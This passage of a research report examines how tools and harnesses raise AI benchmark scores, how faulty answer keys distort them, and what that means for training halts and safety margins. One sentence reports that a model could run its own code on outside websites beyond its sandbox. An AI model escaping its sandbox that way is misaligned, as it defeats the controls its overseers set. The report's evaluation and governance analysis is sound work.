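| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

Among the Claude models, the gain from tools fell from 8.1 points for the weakest model to 4.1 for the strongest. With 2,500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall fall is probably real. The scores of the five strongest models spanned 4.3 points without tools and 1.4 points with them.

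Changes in the tests may explain part of the fall. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, and its harness compacted the context along the way, according to a summary of its results titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Mythos 5 had a limit of 1 million tokens and no compaction. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens web pages to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. It had found that a model could otherwise run its own code on outside websites, beyond its sandbox.

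Newer models do not seem to benefit less from tools in general. Anthropic also tested three of these models on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks on reading specialised charts, with and without a code environment and a way to crop images. With these tools, Opus 5 rose from 29.6 to 83.0 percent, Fable 5 from 36.6 to 84.2 and Fable 5.1 from 42.6 to 86.2. The gain in points shrank here too, but the tools closed about 76 percent of the gap to a perfect score for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and 75 percent for Fable 5.

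On HLE, newer models may recall more of the facts and do more of the calculations unaided. Tools would then duplicate what the models can already do, which is also why a calculator was nearly useless on school problems. Many of the remaining points may also be out of reach for any model because the answer keys are wrong.

### Faulty answer keys and a false ceiling

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail tends to raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models can answer 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question doesn't match its key. The faulty share rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Expert review should remove some of these questions, but reviewers may not have time to solve every problem from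 scratch.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how common such faults are in six physics tests, including the physics part of HLE. The team, led from Yale University, gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 HLE physics questions that have no images. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics doctoral students reviewed those 98 and found that 86 had a faulty question or answer key. In four more, the grader had rejected a correct answer, and the other eight were the model's own mistakes.

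One incorrect answer key gave −√2 as the value of (1 − cos a) ÷ (1 − cos b), where a and b are angles between stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio cannot be negative. The solution behind the key had the right algebra but a mistake in the last line. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score with tools rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The score rose because the test had fewer questions. On average, the model answered about 95 of the original 202 correctly and about 91 of the remaining 116. The students looked for faults only in questions the model had failed, so any faulty question whose answer key the model happened to match stayed in the test. This probably makes 78.7 percent somewhat too high.

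The count of 86 is also uncertain. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third review settled. The students also saw an AI's preliminary review, which could have influenced them. Even if a third of the 86 questions were sound, 57 faulty ones would remain, more than a quarter of the 202.

Other subjects have similar problems. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by FutureHouse, an AI research organisation, which found that about 30 percent of HLE's answers in chemistry and biology were probably wrong. If that were true of the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 70 percent. Measured against that ceiling, tools would have closed 38 percent of the gap for GPT-5.5 and 45 percent for Fable 5.1, so the share would no longer be lower for the stronger model. The true ceiling is unknown, and a model can sometimes match a wrong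 answer in the key, but a shrinking gain on HLE is only weak evidence that tools are becoming less useful.

### Physics problems that nobody can look up

The second test, CritPt, comes closer to research. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 physicists wrote 71 challenges from their own work, on topics from quantum computing to black holes. The physicists compare the challenges to warm-up projects a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. Each challenge took an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort to create. The team published the solution to one and kept the other 70 private for testing.

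GPT-5 was the best of the ten models tested. The table shows its average over five attempts, both on whole challenges and on the smaller steps the physicists had divided them into.

| Tools | Whole challenges | Smaller steps | Cost per attempt at a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 15.3% | $0.27 |
| Code | 10.6% | 20.0% | $0.16 |
| Code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | $0.58 |

Code and search together more than doubled GPT-5's score on whole challenges but closed only 7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the gain came from code. Search more than tripled the cost and added 2 points, or about seven more correct answers in 350 attempts, which could easily be chance.

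Search added little because Zhu and colleagues designed the problems so that a search could find the method but not the answer. Some problems change a published result so that its answer no longer applies. Others apply a known method to a new system, or ask for a step that a published paper left out. The answers are also hard to guess, since most include a long decimal, a large integer or a complicated formula instead of a common value such as 0 or π.

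Giving GPT-5 the correct answers to earlier steps helped it about as much as code did. Without tools, its score on the smaller steps rose from 15.3 to 20.0 percent when the researchers supplied those answers. Many of its failures on later steps may therefore have come from earlier mistakes.

### A million combinations of errors

The published challenge is about quantum computers, which store information in error-prone qubits. A code spreads two qubits' worth of information over four physical qubits, so that the computer can detect many errors but not correct them. A circuit prepares the qubits using five two-qubit gates. After each gate, an error occurs with probability p and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. The computer discards every run in which it detects an error. The model has to find a formula for the fidelity of the remaining runs, which is roughly the chance that the stored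 state is right.

Each gate can have no error or one of 15, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. A program can follow each combination through the circuit and add up the probabilities:

fidelity = 1 − (chance of a harmful error that goes undetected ÷ chance that the computer detects no error)

In the correct answer, both chances are polynomials with terms up to p⁵. If p is 1 percent, the computer keeps about 95.6 percent of runs, and about 7 in every 100,000 kept runs are wrong.

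GPT-5 attempted this question in three settings: with the question alone, after two easier steps, and after the same steps with their correct answers supplied. Across the three settings, it had 15 attempts with each set of tools. It never got the answer without tools, but succeeded 13 times with code and 8 times with code and web search. The drop with web search may be chance, although Zhu and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 sometimes retrieved a lot of web text before judging whether it was relevant.

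Without tools, GPT-5 had solved both easier steps every time. Those steps apply the same reasoning to a circuit with two gates, so the model could apparently use the method but could not carry out the larger count. It made up the numbers it needed instead. The physicist who reviewed the answers found that the failing models never indicated they were stuck and gave long justifications for clearly wrong answers. On the second step, the better models made subtler mistakes in otherwise plausible algebra. The physicist considered these mistakes more dangerous to a researcher than obvious guesses.

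Code closed the gap on this problem because the difficulty was in carrying out the solution. It seemed to help little on most of the others, since GPT-5 with code solved only 6 of the 70 private challenges in at least four attempts out of five. Zhu and colleagues concluded that coding tools could not overcome the models' basic weaknesses in reasoning, and suggested that CritPt might remain difficult for new models for a substantial time.

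### From 32 to 87 percent

Scores rose within a year but stayed low. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs the same 70 challenges with the original grading system. Anthropic quotes the company's scores of 20.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 27.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 28.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.3 percent.

Ansari and colleagues then had specialists examine 56 of the challenges, as many as they had the people and expertise to check. The official answers are private, so the specialists worked out their own. They found faults in 21 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped the other two. One challenge asked for the energy of a magnetic model without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The specialists fixed it by stating the convention and left the physics unchanged.

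| GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt | Number of challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answers and automatic grader | 70 | 32.3% |
| Specialists' answers and new grader, original questions | 56 | 82.6% |
| Specialists' answers and new grader, after repairs | 54 | 87.5% |

The score therefore rose by 50.3 points before anyone changed a question. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two added only 4.9 more.

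Grading does not account for all of the 50.3-point rise, because other conditions changed too. The 56 challenges may have been easier than the 14 that the specialists left out, but that can explain only a small part of the rise. The original score amounts to about 22.6 correct answers per run, and even if all of them had been among the 56, the score on those would have been only 40.4 percent.

Tools are harder to rule out, because GPT-5.6 Sol had them in the audit and Ansari and colleagues do not say whether it had them when Artificial Analysis tested it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit, and its score still rose from 17.7 to 54.6 percent. Even if all its original correct answers were among the 54 challenges in the final set, its original score on that set would have been only 23 percent, so at least 31 points of the rise probably came from new answers, new grading and repairs.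 Tools may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's rise, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

It is less clear what was wrong with the original grading. The official program requires every part of an answer to match, and exact results must agree to 12 significant digits, so it may have rejected correct answers because of how they were written. This happened often in two of the other physics tests that Ansari and colleagues audited. For example, one program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. But Artificial Analysis does not publish its grade for each CritPt question, so the auditors could not see which answers the official program had rejected. Some of the official answers may also be wrong.

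The new grading also has weaknesses. A single specialist worked out each answer, whereas the original answers had gone through several rounds of review. The specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results. If some relied on a model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, the new key would count those mistakes as correct. A language model also did the final comparison and may have been too lenient.

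However, a separate correction of the same test supports the high scores. Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent after Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements. Anthropic used a different model, question set and judge, so it means little that 88.4 is close to 87.5. Still, both scores are far above the official ones.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a cleaner measure of how much faulty questions and answer keys can lower a score. Specialists reviewed every problem, including those the model had answered correctly, then repaired 29 and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues used the same grader and tools before and after these changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, a much larger effect than the repairs had on CritPt.

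For CritPt, the safest comparison over time uses the original grading throughout. GPT-5 scored 5.7 percent without tools and 12.6 percent with code and search, a gain of 6.9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent, which is 26.6 points more than GPT-5 without tools, although it ran at a higher effort setting. If Artificial Analysis did give it tools, the fair comparison is with GPT-5's 12.6 percent, and the difference is 19.7 points. Better weights therefore raised the score about three times as much as tools had, or more, and the new grading may have raised it further.

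Faulty grading probably also led to an underestimate of how much tools helped GPT-5. Nobody has regraded its answers, but if the original system gave credit for only half of the correct ones, GPT-5 would have solved about 11 percent of the challenges without tools and 25 percent with them, a gain of 14 points instead of 7. A low score with tools in 2025 was thus a poor guide to what language models could not do, because part of the shortfall came from the test and newer models closed another part.

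Test-makers have started to replace both exams. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE and CritPt among its older tests. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond and a hard subset of CritPt's second version.

### What the model still gets wrong

Across the six corrected tests, Ansari and colleagues found 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in at most one of four attempts. Of these, 19 came from HLE's physics part and six from CritPt. The model often got the physics right and made its mistake elsewhere.

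In some cases the model answered a slightly different question from the one asked. One problem asked for the sum of three whole numbers that describe the symmetry of certain particle diagrams. In all four attempts the model found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals and got 35/384 instead of 192. A calculator would not have prevented this error, because the model added the reciprocals correctly.

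The model also overlooked cases that a question allowed. One problem asked whether a material must be superconducting. The model answered yes, but the question allowed the electrons' rate of hopping between sites to be zero, and a material in which electrons cannot move is not a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge about how particles respond to light, the model did not account for the possibility that some quantities were complex numbers, which can change the sign of the result.

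Other mistakes came from applying a sound result where it did not hold. In a problem about a shell that explodes in flight, the model used the centre of mass of the fragments' landing points. The centre of mass describes all the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times. In another problem, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a paper on a related but different quantity. The model needed to check whether the paper's result applied. A better search engine would not have prevented the error, because the paper was correct.

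For all these questions, an expert has already done much of the formulation by choosing the system, stating the assumptions and making sure that an answer exists. Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, where nobody had done this work. Similar agents had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but these agents made considerably less progress and did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

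## What a tool is worth in training compute, and what follows when training stops

Ten points gained on a chemistry test and ten on a physics test may represent very different amounts of progress. To put such gains on one scale, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more training would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

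1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model would reach the with-tools score unaided.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a family of models scores 40 percent on a test after 10²³ training operations, 55 percent after 10²⁴ and 70 percent after 10²⁵. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. If the smallest model scores 50.5 percent with a search engine, it has gained 10.5 points, and

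compute-equivalent gain = 10^(10.5 ÷ 15) = 10^0.7 ≈ 5

On this test, search has helped the model as much as five times the training compute would have.

Suppose that on another test a tenfold increase in training compute adds only 5 points. The same gain of 10.5 points from the tool is then worth 10^2.1, or about 126, times the compute. A high figure can therefore mean either that the tool helps a lot or that more training barely helps.

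### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a small model using some technique beat a larger model without it. Each case gives a minimum for the gain from that technique. They ran no experiments of their own. The range in their summary, 5 to 20 times the training compute, covers prompting and better training data as well as tools. The table shows the estimates for tools. RETRO is a method of adding retrieval to a finished model.

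| Method | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer | Question answering | More than 7 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer | Translation | About 1 (no gain) | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT | Long answers to questions | About 13 | About 0.01% |
| RETRO | Predicting text, best of four sets | About 43 | Under 3.3% |
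| RETRO | Predicting text, worst two sets | About 1 | Under 3.3% |

All three methods involved further training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the tools. The WebGPT figure comes from giving the model eight times as many demonstrations of browsing, which helped more than making the model thirteen times as large. It does not compare a model with and without a browser. The Toolformer figure comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which has a different design and training data.

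Some of the other techniques left the weights unchanged. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than 26 times the training compute on one collection of language tests, but only about twice the compute on others. Chain of thought was worth about 9 times the compute on some tests, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

The nearest thing to a tool in this group is LATS, a harness in which a model writes code, tests it and searches among revised versions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS is worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute, at about 80 times the usual cost of running the model. They base this on GPT-3.5 with LATS beating GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, and they put GPT-4's training compute at ten times GPT-3.5's. The estimate is less secure than it looks because it depends on which GPT-4 score is used.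 Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, list a score of 86.9 percent for GPT-3.5 with LATS and four scores for GPT-4 alone that range from 67 to 87 percent, the highest of which GPT-3.5 did not beat.

### Retrieval with the same weights

A cleaner estimate comes from Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models with different amounts of compute, then tested each one with and without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The document store held the same datasets that the models had trained on. To convert scores into compute, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores without retrieval:

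score = 0.25 + 0.6907 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − 22.39)))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing among four options. The curve levels off at 0.94 because some of the test's answer keys are wrong.

The smallest model was trained with 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6 percent with retrieval. According to the curve, a model without retrieval would need 2.98 × 10²² operations to score that well, or 5.28 times as many. This ratio averaged 4.86 across the five models but was only 2.88 for the largest.

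Part of that fall comes from the method. Fang and colleagues divide a compute figure read off the curve by the compute the model actually used, and the models do not lie exactly on the curve. The largest one scored only as well as the curve predicts for a model with about three quarters of its compute. In the last column of the table, both compute figures come from the curve.

| Training compute | Alone | With retrieval | Gain in points | Reported ratio | Ratio with both scores read off the curve |
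|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 2.88 | 3.9 |

On this reading, the gain in training compute still falls as models grow, but it levels off at about 4. The gain in points keeps shrinking, as it did on expert science questions, so a shrinking gain in points does not show that tools are becoming worth less training compute.

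Copies of the test in the document store do not seem to explain the result. About 14 percent of the MMLU questions appeared in the training data, but the gain was nearly as large after Fang and colleagues removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the questions. The models were mostly recovering information they had seen in training but had failed to retain or use.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, found something similar in models with up to 3 billion weights. Retrieving documents a model had trained on gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of retrieving new ones. Small models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, while larger models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A forecast that tools will matter less as models grow could therefore be right about probability but wrong about accuracy.

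For comparison, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training models to reason at length, and letting them do so, raised scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as 10 times the training compute would. Part of that gain came from changing the weights. For one Claude model, thinking longer with the same weights was equivalent to about three times the compute, or roughly half of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI regards these estimates as highly uncertain.

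### Where the ratio breaks down

The calculation assumes that more training of the same kind would eventually produce the same score, which is false for some tasks. For example, models could answer almost none of LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events without search. Training on a hundred times more text from before those events would not help, so the curve is flat and C′ does not exist. The same is true of questions about a company's private database. Newer training data could supply the news, but that means changing the data rather than adding compute.

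The ratio also varies within a single test. Fang and colleagues found an average ratio of 6.2 for science and engineering subjects and 2.5 for the humanities. The ratio can fall below 1 when a tool lowers a model's score. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use a scientific simulator, tools raised the scores of strong and mid-level models but lowered those of weaker ones.

A ratio for one tool also doesn't show how much it adds when combined with another. If retrieval is worth 4 times the compute and an interpreter 3 times, the two together might be worth 12 times on a task that needs both, or only 4 times on a task that needs no calculation. Fang and colleagues measured one combination, using Llama 3.1 8B with unchanged weights. Taking the most common of several answers was worth 2.10 times the compute, and retrieval was worth 3.56 times. Using both was worth 8.14 times, slightly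 more than the product of the two, 7.5. The gains roughly multiplied, perhaps because taking the most common answer removes occasional slips while retrieval supplies facts. The gains from two search tools would probably overlap much more.

### Forecasting gains for a model that already exists

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can keep adding new tools to the model for years. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly such a model would improve, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI.

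They started from Davidson and colleagues' estimates, added others, and lowered many of them by judgement to suit an "average task". They then combined five categories of technique with a formula that discounts each smaller gain more heavily:

total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

C₀ is the largest category's gain and C₄ is the smallest. With only two categories, worth 20 and 5 times the compute, the total would be 20 × 5^0.6, or about 53, instead of the 100 you would get by multiplying the two gains.

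Lifland and colleagues tracked the total as new techniques appeared and estimated that it grows about tenfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent of 0.6, which is a guess. An exponent of 0.3 gives about fourfold growth a year, and 0.8 gives about 40-fold. Over two years, the total could therefore grow to between about 16 and 1,600 times the original compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a lower rate of threefold a year, which it calls "purported".

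Tools account for a small part of the forecast gain. The final gains in the table are 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for harnesses and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, and leaving out tools would reduce it by a factor of only 1.4. The largest category, better training data, consists of further training, which a halt might forbid.

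The total also looks too high for any single model. Lifland and colleagues doubt that such techniques could bring GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, and suggest that its possible gain there is therefore less than 10,000. They describe their numbers as guesswork, published to get comments before they ran experiments. They came to think that compute-equivalent gain has serious flaws, especially over long periods, and recommend tracking performance directly.

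### Stopping training does not freeze the system

Suppose governments agree that a developer must stop training a model once it scores 60 percent on a test of a dangerous skill. A model reaches 59 percent without tools, and its developer stops. If a search engine and an interpreter then raise the score to 70 percent, the system has passed the limit without further training. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a change of harness might also be enough to pass it.

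A limit on training compute would still allow developers to add tools to a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and ban further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³. Toolformer's extra training took about 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-thousandth of that last limit. Connecting a tool to a model with fixed weights takes no training.

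Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, written during a MIRI fellowship, asks a similar question about longer reasoning rather than tools. To reach 70 percent on a set of hard science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Running a model for longer can therefore replace some training. The post puts the difference in tokens at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts above imply about 14 times. More tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute are still useful but should allow for gains from longer reasoning.

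A model of a given size may need a harness for some abilities, no matter how long it trains. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models without a harness to match the results of a model that had one. Models of the same size performed worse than the original system, although larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

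Existing models could also keep improving the software around them, called a harness, after training stops. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that harnesses raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, and that those built by stronger models helped more than those it built for itself. But the best harnesses relied on patterns in the test questions, so the gains may not carry over to other work.

### Why the remaining gains may be small

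When a model already scores near the maximum on a test, a tool can add few points, and perhaps none if the remaining failures come from faulty answer keys or mistakes in formulating the problem. This is reassuring about a halt in training only if the test covers the abilities that matter, because a model that scores near the maximum on an easy test may still gain a great deal from tools on a harder one.

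Comparing good harnesses with each other gives better evidence that gains run out. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, compared METR's own general harnesses with two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. It estimated how long a task each system could complete on its own, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a very simple loop. GPT-5 probably did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's harness, but the difference could be chance. All four set-ups let the model act and read the results, so the comparison shows only that these elaborate harnesses added little to plainer ones.

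An analysis of 18 models by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggests the opposite. In the best cases, changing the harness let a model reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they equate with roughly two years of progress in making models cheaper to run. But most of their comparisons set a harness built for one test against a single general-purpose harness, and if that baseline was weak, the gain would look large. They also found that a harness could help one model and hurt another. They could not tell from their data how much room for improvement is left.

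Extra computation may explain part of such gains. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the harnesses that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 also cost more to run. But agents that got further played more levels, so their success may have caused some of the extra cost.

On this evidence, a halt to training would probably slow progress a good deal, because the gains from adding tools to one set of weights seem to be limited. It would not stop progress immediately. Anyone choosing the capability level at which to halt would have to set it below the level they feared, and nobody has good evidence on how far below. A direct test would keep one model's weights fixed for several years and add each new generation of tools to it. Lifland and colleagues proposed experiments with fixed models for this reason.

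### Testing with tools, safety margins and retesting

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available and treat the result as a minimum. Their safety buffer then covers techniques not yet invented. As an example, they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model with a 10 percent success rate has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

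A margin can also have a time limit. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the trend in task length six months ahead and judged that further development in that time would pose low risk for the threats it considered, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Such a judgement makes sense only if someone repeats the tests. Growth of 3 times a year amounts to a factor of 1.7 over six months, and SaferAI's 10 times a year amounts to 3.2.

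Even when a model has the right tools, testers can underestimate it by stopping it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with far larger token budgets than usual on seven tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the limit was 5 million tokens instead of the typical 64,000. Scores rose substantially on several tests, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. If testers add a margin to a model's score to allow for stopping too early, and base it on how much an older model gained from a larger budget, the margin may therefore be too small for a newer model.

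Some of these runs also made the test easier, because the model could find out from the harness whether each answer was correct and try again. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this feedback, but someone designing a new chemical usually does not. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran five of the tests without feedback. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and stating the test's rules.

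Gundlach and colleagues suggest that testers who want to know the most a model can do should run it in several harnesses and take the best result. They also argue that companies may need to protect their harnesses as well as their weights from theft. They note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still watch for dangerous uses, limit access and withdraw features after release if a new tool makes the model more capable than expected. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes more generally that policy may need to anticipate such improvements. Once a developer has published the weights, retesting can reveal a new danger, but the developer cannot recall the copies, so the margin has to be large enough before release.
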